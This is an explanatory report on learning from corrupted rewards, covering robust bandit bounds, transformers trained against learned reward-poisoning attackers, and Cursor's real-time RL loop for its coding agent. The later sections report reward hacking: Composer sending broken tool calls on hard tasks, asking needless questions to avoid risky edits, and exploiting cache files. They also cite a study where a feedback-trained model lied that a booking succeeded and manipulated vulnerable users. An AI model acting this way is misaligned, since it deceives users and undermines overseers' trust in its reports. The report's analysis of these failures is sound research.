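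Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, replace the multiplier with a limit on influence that the algorithm sets separately for each action. They study a harder problem than a fixed set of routes, because the true rewards may also change in every round. Their algorithm knows C, and its regret, counted in true rewards, is at most of order

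√(dT log K) + dC

where d is the number of features that describe an action. For general sets of actions the first term becomes d√T, whereas the best earlier result had √(d³T). With ten features and a million rounds, that is a fall from about 32,000 to 10,000. Both terms match known lower limits, apart from logarithms. For general sets, however, the method needs computing that grows exponentially with d, and Di and Gu leave an efficient version as an open problem.

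### Tasks with many steps

In episodic reinforcement learning, the agent makes a series of attempts of fixed length and returns to a starting state after each one. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea of fast and slow learners to these tasks and allows for false dynamics as well as false rewards. Its guarantee contains the square of C, so it soon becomes uninformative as C grows.

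Wei and colleagues reduced the regret's dependence on the corruption level C from quadratic to linear. They run several learners at once, each built for a different assumed level of corruption. Learners that assume more corruption tolerate more of it but learn more slowly. A supervising algorithm picks one learner in each episode and compares their results to find which assumption fits. The total regret is of order √T + C, which matches the lower bound, and the method does not require C as an input.

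The table shows what these formulas give for a million episodes, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the task, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful. The middle row comes from an algorithm designed for real changes.

| Regret bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues: (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | more than a million | more than a million |
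| Method for changing environments: √T + C^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 47,000 | 101,000 | 216,000 |
| Wei and colleagues: √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

A figure above a million guarantees nothing, because an agent cannot lose more than one unit of reward per episode.

False dynamics are harder to withstand than false rewards. Wei and colleagues note that algorithms can handle rewards that an adversary chooses in every episode with almost no loss in performance, provided the dynamics stay fixed. If the adversary also controls the dynamics, the task can become practically impossible to learn. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a best possible regret of order √((SA)^H K) against a demanding benchmark, for S states, A actions, H steps and K episodes. With only ten states, four actions and five steps, (SA)^H is about 100 million, and the agent needs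 far more episodes than that before its average regret becomes small. Useful guarantees must therefore assume that corruption is limited.

### The price of not knowing C

An operator seldom knows C, the amount of corruption in the feedback. The results for unknown C hold against weak adversaries, who cannot see the agent's current action. The guarantees are weaker against strong adversaries, who can see it.

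*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes the trade-off between learning quickly from true feedback and resisting corruption. If an algorithm does not know C and has regret of at most R when all its feedback is true, a strong adversary can use corruption of order R/d to make it lose reward in proportion to the number of rounds. When T is a million, d is 10 and R is 10,000, this takes corruption of order 1,000, or a thousandth of the number of rounds. With a better algorithm that lowers R to 2,000, it takes only about 200.

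*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves a related limit for a seller that learns which prices to set. No algorithm that doesn't know the corruption level C can keep its regret within order C + log T with probability at least 1 − 1/T for every C. This holds even if the attacker plans the whole attack in advance.

An upper estimate of C restores the guarantee, and an overestimate is safe but can increase regret. The operator must get this estimate from outside the reward stream, for example from the number of customer accounts a competitor could plausibly control. Even then, the guarantees leave out constant factors that may be large in practice. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained an agent against attacks and found that learned attackers did less damage to it than to robust bandit algorithms.

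### Which rewards the regret counts

Regret under corruption can mean different things in different papers. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme compute it from the rewards after the attacker has changed them, whereas Wei and colleagues use the true rewards. Ito shows that the two measures differ by at most 2C over a whole run.

That difference can be most of the regret. Ito analyses a learner that sees the results of all N options after each round. Counted in observed rewards, its regret is of order

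(log N)/Δ + √(C (log N)/Δ)

while in true rewards the second term becomes C. With ten options, a gap of 0.1 and C = 400, the formulas give about 119 and 423. Ito recommends the observed measure when the corruption changes the outcome itself, and the true measure when it changes only what the learner sees. A faulty delivery sensor is the second kind, so its operator should use the larger figure.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound with a similar square root for episodic tasks, U + √(UC) plus a term that does not depend on C. U contains the factor H²S⁴A, which is already a million for ten states, four actions and five steps, so the bound is not very informative for a short deployment.

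### Why real changes need the opposite response

Corruption is formally a special case of a changing environment, because the rewards change when a false episode begins and change back when it ends. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues therefore count each corrupted episode as two changes. An algorithm designed for changing environments thus also has a guarantee against corruption, but a much weaker one, as the table shows.

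The deeper problem is that the two kinds of guarantee favour opposite behaviour. In the earlier example of two routes, suppose A's reported success rate briefly falls from 0.8 to 0.4, below B's 0.5. If the drop is real, the robot loses reward by staying on A, which increases its dynamic regret. If the drop is false, the robot loses reward by switching to B, which increases its regret against the best fixed policy, counted in true rewards.

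An algorithm's guarantee depends on an assumption about which case applies. Research on corruption usually assumes that the true rewards are fixed, so any departure from them is false by definition. Di and Gu allow the true rewards to change, but they compare the learner with the best single action over the whole period. A robot could satisfy their guarantee and still ignore a building site that opens halfway through, just as the frozen policy in the earlier example had no regret against the best single route.

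A limit on C allows a compromise between resisting false reports and reacting to real changes. If an attacker can falsify at most 60 reports, w = 200 is the shortest window that withstands the attack, ignoring chance variation. The robot then takes about 150 trips to react to a true fall to 0.4, and loses 15 successes compared with switching to B immediately. This compromise does not work for a sensor that permanently misses half of all successes, because C then grows with every trip.

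### Corrupted human preferences

People who compare two recordings of an agent's behaviour can also give false answers. Hosseini and colleagues' method learns how much to trust each rater. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) instead weights each comparison.

After every episode, their agent asks whether its behaviour was better than a fixed reference. An attacker sees the honest answer and may reverse it, up to C times in K episodes. Before the answer arrives, the algorithm calculates an uncertainty score u, which is high when it has little earlier data about behaviour of this type. The comparison then receives the weight

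w = min(1, χ/u)

where χ is a constant that the designer chooses. With χ = 0.1, a comparison with u = 0.05 counts in full and one with u = 0.5 counts for a fifth. The product of w and u never exceeds χ, which limits the combined effect of C reversed answers to χC.

This weight protects the estimates that a single answer would otherwise influence most. Unlike the trust weights of Zhang and colleagues, it is not designed to detect false feedback. It also reduces the influence of honest answers about unfamiliar behaviour, so it may slow an agent's adaptation just after conditions change.

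Ni and Lai judge policies by their average result in the worst fraction α of cases, which suits tasks where rare failures are costly. When the agent already knows the dynamics, regret is of order

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where d is the number of features and κ reflects how strongly answers depend on differences in reward. With α = 0.2, concentrating on the worst fifth of cases multiplies the ordinary cost of learning by about 2.2 but the cost of reversed answers by 5. An agent that aims to avoid disasters is therefore more sensitive to false feedback than one that maximises its average.

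In a small simulated task with nine choices, run for 6,000 episodes with 20 reversed answers, the method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack. A robust method that weighted every answer equally had an average regret of 5,367 to 5,505. When the agent also had to learn the dynamics, average regret rose to 3,559 to 3,630 for the first method and 5,943 to 6,026 for the equal-weight method.

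A third method, which did not account for corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either robust method because it assumed less uncertainty. Over a short deployment, protection against false feedback can increase regret more than the attack would have. With 80 reversed answers, however, the third method's estimated range excluded the true reward at some point in all ten runs, while the ranges from both robust methods always included it.

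### Keeping the frozen policy beside a learner

The guarantees above mostly concern small or simple tasks. With deep networks, a practical precaution is to keep the original policy unchanged and train a second one alongside it, as in a method called policy expansion. In each state, both policies propose an action, and the system favours the action with the higher critic value.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, adapt the method to corrupted data. They found that training on such data led a policy to spread small probabilities over many poor actions. This does little harm while the agent always takes its most probable action, but once it starts exploring, it tries those poor actions.

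Their version gives each proposed action a score:

score(a) = exp(3Q(s, a)) + 0.1 × clip[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / π(a | s)]

Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate for the action, and V(s) is its estimate for the state. π(a | s) is the probability the proposing policy gave the action. The clip keeps the fraction between −10,000 and 100. The main experiments use the values 3 and 0.1. The system chooses each action with a probability equal to its score divided by the sum of the two scores.

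Suppose V is 0.9. The frozen policy proposes an action with a Q of 1.0 and a probability of 0.5, and the learner proposes one with a Q of 0.8 and a probability of 0.001. Ordinary policy expansion scores the actions using only the exponential terms, 20.1 and 11.0, so it picks the learner's action 35% of the time. The added term lowers the learner's score to 1.0, which reduces that share to 5%. An action that is both poor and improbable is probably a product of corruption, so the method seldom tries it. The formula as printed can give a negative score to an even less probable action, so an implementation needs another rule, such as treating negative scores as zero.

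He and colleagues tested three simulated robots with four kinds of corrupted data. The table averages the scores over the robots. In all cases the pretraining used an algorithm designed to withstand corruption.

| What was false | After pretraining | Further training of the same policy | Frozen policy beside a learner | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
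| Actions | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Dynamics | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Average | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Further training of the same policy lowered the average score, while the full method raised it by 29%. Keeping a frozen policy beside a new one accounted for more than half of the difference, without the extra term that He and colleagues added. The benefit was large for false rewards and false actions but small for false dynamics. With false observations, even the full method scored slightly below the pretrained policy.

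In these experiments, He and colleagues corrupted 30% of the pretraining data, and then half of the attempts during online learning. A policy pretrained on false data has more room for improvement than a clean-trained one, so the 29% may overstate what a clean-trained agent would gain. They corrupted only the stored records, so the robot still saw its surroundings correctly when it acted. A deployed robot with a faulty camera would act on false images as well as learn from them.

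False rewards can't change a frozen policy, but they can affect the choice between the two policies, because that choice depends on a critic that keeps learning from the corrupted records. In the example above, if false rewards raise the critic's estimate for the learner's action from 0.8 to 2, its exponential term grows from 11 to 403. The system then picks that action at least 95% of the time, so the frozen policy has almost no influence on what the robot does.

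One of Wei and colleagues' algorithms takes a more cautious approach. Once a policy appears best, the system follows it in most rounds and follows a learning algorithm in the others, which it picks at random. It keeps comparing their rewards and updates its estimate of how much better the fixed policy is. When one policy is clearly better than all others, this reduces the corruption-independent part of the regret from order √T to order 1/Δ. The guarantee still includes C because the comparison uses observed rewards, which may be corrupted.

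A delivery company could itself fix the share of trips given to the frozen policy and to the learner, which hedges in the same way as dividing trips between the two routes. If the frozen policy takes A on 90% of trips and the learner takes B on the rest, the company loses an average of 0.03 per trip when the reports are false and 0.09 when A has truly fallen to 0.4. The company should confirm the learner's results with trusted checks before giving it a larger share.

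## Preparing an agent for false rewards before deployment

People write robust rules such as the trimmed mean by hand. An agent that adapts through context acquires its learning rule during training, so engineers can try to train it to resist false rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues did this with a model called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and measured the drawbacks of the added resistance.

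### How the model learns a task from its context

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on many small tasks whose best actions they knew. Each training example contains a record D of actions and rewards from one task, a state s from the same task, and the best action a* in that state. The network learns to predict a* by minimising

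−log M(a* | s, D)

where M(a* | s, D) is the probability it gives to the best action. The record can come from random behaviour, because the network uses it only to work out which task it faces.

In deployment, the weights stay fixed and the record starts empty. The network draws an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the result to the record and repeats. While the record is short, many actions could still be the best, so the network tries a variety of them. On simple choice problems, it explored about as efficiently as the best hand-designed algorithms without being trained to explore. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), a transformer trained only on randomly generated tasks also improved its policy in context on an unfamiliar task, a small grid where it had to get around a cliff.

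Under idealised assumptions, Lee, Xie and colleagues prove that their model performs posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes this as three steps:

1. The network implicitly works out how probable each task is, given the record.
2. It draws one task at random according to those probabilities.
3. It takes the best action for that task.

Suppose a delivery robot is trained on two equally common kinds of town. Route B succeeds on 50% of trips in both kinds, while route A succeeds on 80% in the first and 40% in the second. In a new town, the robot makes ten trips on A and records four successes. That result is about 46 times as likely in the second kind of town as in the first (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ against 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶), so the robot now takes B about 98% of the time.

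That calculation treats every recorded reward as true, because every reward in training was true. If A had succeeded eight times but a faulty sensor had missed four of those successes, the robot would have the same confidence in B. Training on additional clean tasks would not correct this, since none of them would contain a false reward.

### The attacker and its budget

In the attack model, the agent sees the attacker's reward instead of the true one with probability ε at each step. The main test is a bandit problem with five options. When the attacker interferes with option i, the agent sees

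r† = r + φᵢ

where r is the true reward and φᵢ is a fixed amount for that option. The attacker learns the five amounts by trial and error, and its own score is

−(true reward the agent earns) − 10 × max(0, ‖φ‖ − B)

Here ‖φ‖ is √(φ₁² + … + φ₅²) and B is the budget. Another term limits how random the false rewards can be. With B = 3, the attacker can lower one option's reward by 3, or lower one by 2.1 and raise another by 2.1. The budget is soft, because exceeding it by 0.1 takes only one point off the attacker's score, and the attacker still comes out ahead if the agent then loses more than one point of true reward.

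The options' true average rewards lie between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.4, lowering an option's reward by 2.1 reduces its observed average by about 0.85, enough to make most good options look bad.

### Training against attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues start from a transformer that has finished its clean training. They then add a second stage:

1. They draw 200 tasks and assign each one its own attacker.
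2. The agent acts in every task for 500 steps while the attackers interfere. The agent's record contains the rewards it saw, and a separate record for the attacker contains the true ones.
3. Each attacker adjusts its amounts to reduce the agent's true reward.
4. The agent trains to predict the truly best action from its corrupted record.
5. The agent and attackers repeat this for 20 rounds.

The agent's regret rises sharply in the first few rounds, then falls as the agent adapts. After 3.4 hours of clean training, the second stage took about 0.4 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

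The training labels in step 4 are always correct, so the agent can learn what a corrupted record looks like when a given action is best. Suppose an option has a true average of 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 2.1 from 40% of its rewards. The overall average falls to −0.04, but 60% of the rewards still cluster around 0.8 and the rest around −1.3. An agent trained on many such records can learn to rely on the larger cluster. It can also learn that an uncorrupted reward of −1.3 is almost impossible in these tasks, because rewards vary around their averages with a standard deviation of only 0.3.

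### Results with five options

The table shows average regret over 500 steps with ε = 0.4 and B = 3. An agent choosing at random would have regret of about 167. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm that does posterior sampling with a hand-written formula. The trimmed-mean rule discards the highest and lowest 40% of each option's rewards.

| Method | No attack | Attacker trained on that method | Random attack |
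|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Adversarially trained transformer | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Trimmed-mean rule | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

The trimmed mean fails here because so many false rewards lie on one side. For the option worth 0.8, trimming removes the false 40% at the bottom and the highest 40%, all of them true. The lowest third of the true rewards remains and averages about 0.47. If the attacker also raises an option worth 0.3 by 2.1, its trimmed mean becomes about 0.63, so the rule ranks the worse option higher. The rule accounts for what fraction of the rewards may be false, but not for which values are plausible.

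Sasnauskas and colleagues chose settings that favoured the hand-designed methods. A robust version of Thompson sampling did worse than the ordinary version when they set it to the theoretically recommended value, which is the actual amount of corruption (about 120). With a setting of 0.5, its regret was 92.5, slightly better than the ordinary version's 94.3.

Training against learned attackers was also much better than training on random attacks. A transformer trained on random attacks had a regret of about 40 against an attacker trained on the clean model. Its regret without an attack was 20.6, so it also lost more clean performance than the transformer trained against learned attackers.

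The random attacks in the last column of the table also use fixed amounts, but these are drawn at random within the budget. Preparation gave no advantage against these attacks, which did more damage to the prepared transformer (38.7) than the trained attackers did (24.2). The trained attackers could have used the same amounts, so they had not found the strongest attack available, and 24.2 understates the worst case. This may be partly because they had trained against a different copy of the transformer. Testing with such attackers shows that the defence works against attackers the agent has not encountered, but a real attacker might study the finished agent itself.

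In another bandit test, the rewards of ten options depended on two shared unknown numbers. The prepared transformer had a regret of 2.5 under attack, compared with 71.4 for the clean-trained one and 35.4 for a robust algorithm designed for such problems. Because all the options depend on the same two numbers, true rewards from one option can expose false ones from another. The prepared transformer's regret was slightly higher without an attack (3.9). This may be chance, but the false rewards could also have given the transformer a clue, since a trained attacker tends to falsify the rewards that matter most.

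### When the preparation is worth its cost

Preparing the transformer for false rewards raises its regret by 1.5 when nobody attacks and lowers it by 35.2 when a trained attacker does. Preparation therefore lowers expected regret if such attacks occur in more than about 4% of deployments.

The case for the prepared transformer is weaker when attacks are smaller. With 10% of rewards false, its regret was 14.1, compared with 18.9 for the trimmed-mean rule under the same attacker. Without an attack, the trimmed-mean rule had lower regret, at 9.2 versus 11.8. The transformer therefore has lower expected regret only if such attacks occur in more than about 35% of deployments.

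Reducing the attacker's budget from 3 to 1 almost removed the prepared transformer's advantage. When each method faced an attacker trained against it, regret was 29.3 for the prepared transformer, 31.6 for the clean-trained one and 30.1 for Thompson sampling. Smaller changes to rewards do less harm to an ordinary learner, but they are harder to recognise. For example, lowering a reward of 0.8 by 0.7 gives 0.1, which another option might well have given.

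Preparing for weak attacks still helped against stronger ones. A transformer trained with a budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 when attackers had a budget of 3. When the attack budget was 5, its regret was 34.9 under trained attackers. Under random attacks it was 69.8, compared with 41.9 for the trimmed-mean rule. On this evidence, a company that expects random sensor faults more than deliberate attacks would have no reason to prefer the prepared transformer.

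### Two navigation tasks

The first navigation task is a grid of 25 squares with two hidden goals. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 2. The agent sees only its own position and has 200 steps. The attacker can change a reward by at most 1 in either direction. Its budget limits ‖φ‖ to 10, which hardly restricts it, since changing the reward for every action in every square by the full 1 would give ‖φ‖ = √125, or about 11.2.

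The second task uses camera images. The agent has 250 steps to find which of four coloured boxes gives a reward, and it receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends beside that box. In both tasks, ε was 0.4. The table gives average true reward, so higher is better.

| Task | Transformer | No attack | Attacker trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Clean-trained | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| Grid | Adversarially trained | 267.4 | 242.2 |
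| Camera images | Clean-trained | 110.0 | 70.2 |
| Camera images | Adversarially trained | 112.7 | 104.8 |

When there was no attack, preparation reduced reward in the grid by 13%, much more than in the bandit test. By the same calculation, preparation is worthwhile in the grid only if trained attackers are present in more than about 29% of deployments. With camera images, preparation did not measurably reduce reward when there was no attack, though the margins of error were between 15 and 24 points.

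In the grid, an attack can also succeed even by raising the reward at the better goal. In one round of training, the attacker added 1 to that reward, so the agent saw a 3. It had never seen a reward of 3 in its clean training, and it settled at a worse square. After the next round of training, the agent ignored the same attack.

A conventional learning algorithm, natural policy gradient, was almost as robust in the grid, where its reward fell only from 241.7 to 228.9 under an attacker trained against it. However, it had first practised for 100 episodes in the same grid, whereas the transformer works out a new grid within one episode. A robot that stays in one place for months may not need to adapt that quickly.

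### Attackers that respond to the agent

The attackers described so far always change an option's reward by the same amount. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which are themselves transformers and read the agent's past actions and true rewards before choosing each false reward. The table shows regret with 95% confidence intervals for the earlier five-option test, with 40% of rewards false.

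| Transformer's preparation | No attack | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against fixed attackers | 13.8 ± 1.2 | 22.8 ± 1.6 | 88.1 ± 20.0 |
| Against adaptive attackers | 21.3 ± 9.0 | 38.0 ± 6.4 | 37.1 ± 6.6 |

Training against fixed attackers gave almost no protection against an adaptive one, with regret of 88.1, about the same as Thompson sampling's 90.2 under the same attacker. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret to 37.1. It also increased regret by an estimated 7.5 when there was no attack, although the wide interval makes that estimate uncertain.

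The increase in regret is clearer under fixed attacks, where adaptive preparation raises it by two-thirds, from 22.8 to 38.0, though Sasnauskas and colleagues call the difference "quite small". If every deployment faced either a fixed or an adaptive attacker, adaptive preparation would have the lower expected regret only when more than about 23% of the attackers were adaptive.

Adaptive attackers can do substantial damage even when few rewards are false. When they could alter only 10% of rewards, the regret of the transformer prepared for fixed attackers rose from 14.1 to 44.6, and Thompson sampling's rose from 27.4 to 91.0. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training against both fixed and adaptive attackers, with several values of ε, but they leave this to future work.

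### The need for correct labels

The method requires the best action for every training example. In a simulator, engineers can often compute this action from the true rewards. For a task as open as delivering parcels in a real city, the best action may be unknown.

Wrong labels weaken the result. When 30% of the labels in the five-option test named the second-best option, regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without one. In the grid, with 30% of the labels wrong, the reward without an attack fell from 267.4 to 190.5, well below the clean-trained transformer's 306.8.

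Lee, Xie and colleagues found that labels from another trained agent worked almost as well as perfect labels in clean training. Sasnauskas and colleagues doubt that this approach will always be possible under attack, and propose adding simulated attacks to existing records instead. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight in training to actions that a learned value function rates highly, which lets a transformer improve on the behaviour in its data. But if that data contained false rewards, the value function could learn from them too.

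### Recovery or a change to the training

The clean-trained transformer did not recover from the attack, and its regret was five times as high as it was without the attack. Adversarial preparation prevents much of this increase, but the prepared agent is no longer purely clean-trained. A company can still add this stage to a clean-trained model before deployment if it has suitable tasks and labels.

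Each test in the experiments also begins with an empty record, so the agent has to learn a new task while under attack. A deployed delivery robot may already have a long record of true rewards. In the example of the two towns, each failure on A triples the odds of the second kind of town, and each success halves them. A clean record of 100 trips with 80 successes would make the first kind almost certain, but 31 reported failures in a row would then make the second kind more likely. In this idealised case, a clean record gives the agent some protection, but only a limited amount. The attack is also never stopped partway through a test, so the results do not show how quickly an agent's behaviour returns to normal once the rewards are true again.

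The true rewards also stay fixed throughout each task, so the prepared agent could learn to treat any surprising reward as probably false. Run and Ding recommend training agents on histories in which old evidence becomes wrong. They list poisoned context, including corrupted rewards, as an open problem for agents in changing environments.

Training on both real changes and attacks would not remove the two-worlds problem. When the two produce identical records, the network can learn only how common each was in training. Suppose A's success rate really falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in 60% of the training cases, and faulty sensors produce the same records in the rest. The network would then take B, which succeeds half the time, on 60% of trips. Over 500 trips, its expected loss is 48, compared with 30 for always taking A. Wrongly leaving A loses three times as much as wrongly staying, but the network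 can't learn this from labels that contain only the best action.

An operator would also struggle to check how the network had interpreted a record, because its beliefs about the task are implicit. *Heuristic Transformer* (2026) proposes adding an explicit belief about the rewards to the network's input to help it reason under uncertainty.

### Robustness on new tasks

Preparing an agent is much more useful if its resistance carries over to tasks where it never trained against an attacker. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that this is possible in a simplified setting. The network receives correctly labelled examples of two classes and must classify a new input that an attacker has slightly altered. With enough layers and examples, an adversarially trained network approaches the lowest error any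 classifier could achieve under attack, even on new tasks. A network with ordinary training cannot approach this error, however much data it has.

The proof also shows why a robust classifier is less accurate on clean inputs. If the features vary independently, an ordinary classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. A robust classifier adds a constant τ to every variance. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10, so an attacker can change the answer by slightly altering the second feature. With τ = 0.5, the weights become 0.67 and 0.20. If the attacker can move the input by a distance of 0.35, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 14%, while the robust one's falls from 85% to 75%. The robust classifier loses seven percentage points of clean accuracy because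 it relies less on the second feature, which is precise but easily altered. Kumano also shows that robust prediction needs more examples.

This result covers an altered input with true examples, whereas reward poisoning falsifies the examples. Two other studies train in-context agents for different dangers. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* adds adversarial variations of the training environments to prepare agents for disturbances in deployment. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) train an agent to keep its accumulated safety costs within a user-set limit, and the agent behaves more cautiously when the limit is lower.

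*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies an attack closer to reward poisoning, in which the attacker alters examples in the context. Adversarial training also made transformers more robust to this attack. As with the delivery robot's averaging window, a longer context helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not a fixed proportion of them.

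## Running the learning loop in a live service

An agent's own resistance to false rewards is only one safeguard, because the operator of a live service also decides which interactions count as feedback, how to turn them into rewards and when to release a new version. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an account of how it does this. Unlike Lyft, which could learn from fares it recorded itself, Cursor has to infer from programmers' reactions whether its agent did good work.

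### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company updates it from live use:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the agent's work.
2. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts the responses into rewards.
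3. It adjusts the model's weights according to these rewards.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts collecting again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the training works best on data from the version the company is currently updating. Jackson and colleagues see a greater risk that training on older data will push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

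The loop has to start with a competent agent. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explains that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Composer therefore trains first in simulated coding environments, where it can attempt the same task many times. Comparing those attempts gives a precise signal. A real request produces only one attempt, and a customer has to deal with any mistakes.

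Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November. On its product page for Composer 2.5, a later version of the agent, Cursor still described releasing an improved model several times a day.

### What the company measured

In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. For example, if 70% of edits stayed in the code before and the 2.28% is a relative change, 71.6% would stay now.

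The company is reporting on its own product, and it does not disclose sample sizes, margins of error, or the details of its reward. If surviving edits are part of that reward, the comparison shows that training raised the number it was meant to raise, which is weaker evidence than an independent measure of code quality would be.

Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next change as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with a simple case. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

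0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things. Collecting data for each update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would accept about 30 (79 × 0.384). Programmers therefore got about as much useful help as before, with fewer suggestions to reject (49 instead of 70 in this example).

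### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally dropped from training any interaction that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those calls.

The table shows the incentive, assuming success earns 1 and failure −1. Dropping an interaction has the same effect on training as a reward of 0.

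| Chance of success | Genuine attempt | Broken call, dropped from training | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

On the hard task, a broken call beats a genuine attempt by 0.6. Training makes failed genuine attempts less likely, which makes the remaining options, including broken calls, more likely, even though training never rewards a broken call directly.

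Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples, as in the last column. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the fault. An operator who looked only at the training data could have missed it, because the data no longer included the relevant interactions.

### Needless questions

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking users for clarification, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Some requests do need clarification, but the reward kept favouring questions however many the agent asked, and the share of interactions in which it edited code began to fall sharply.

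Suppose a good edit gets a reward of 1 and a bad one gets −1. The last column shows one possible fix, a penalty of 0.3 for each question.

| Chance that the edit is good | Edit | Free question | Question with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |

When there is no penalty for asking a question, the agent should ask whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being good. The penalty lowers that threshold to 35%. Cursor says it changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but doesn't describe the change.

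Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. That works for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but a Composer user has asked for work, so a needless question wastes time.

Cursor found this problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code. The survival rate of edits might have hidden it. Suppose 70 of 100 edits survive, and the agent then starts asking questions instead of making the 40 riskiest edits, 16 of which would have survived. Now 54 of 60 edits survive, so the rate has risen from 70% to 90%, although users are getting less done.

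### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives an agent more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that doing so is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. In a live service, users object when they don't get working code, so each attempt to cheat in effect produces a bug report.

Some evidence supports this. Composer's users usually respond within an hour. Cassano also says that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and use tricks there that they do not use in production. Training on real work removes that difference.

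Users' objections help only if they affect the reward. People whose tasks ended in broken tool calls were presumably unhappy, yet Cursor's system discarded those cases before training. An agent cheats where the reward differs from what users want. Jackson and colleagues say that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want, but that is true by definition and doesn't cover the cases where the two differ.

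Simulated training is not automatically clean, but operators can catch cheating there too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these tricks with monitoring tools based on AI agents, without any complaints from users.

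Training on users' approval can teach a model to deceive them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error brought poor ratings.

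In another task, users discussed personal problems with the model, and only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often this would happen in a real service.

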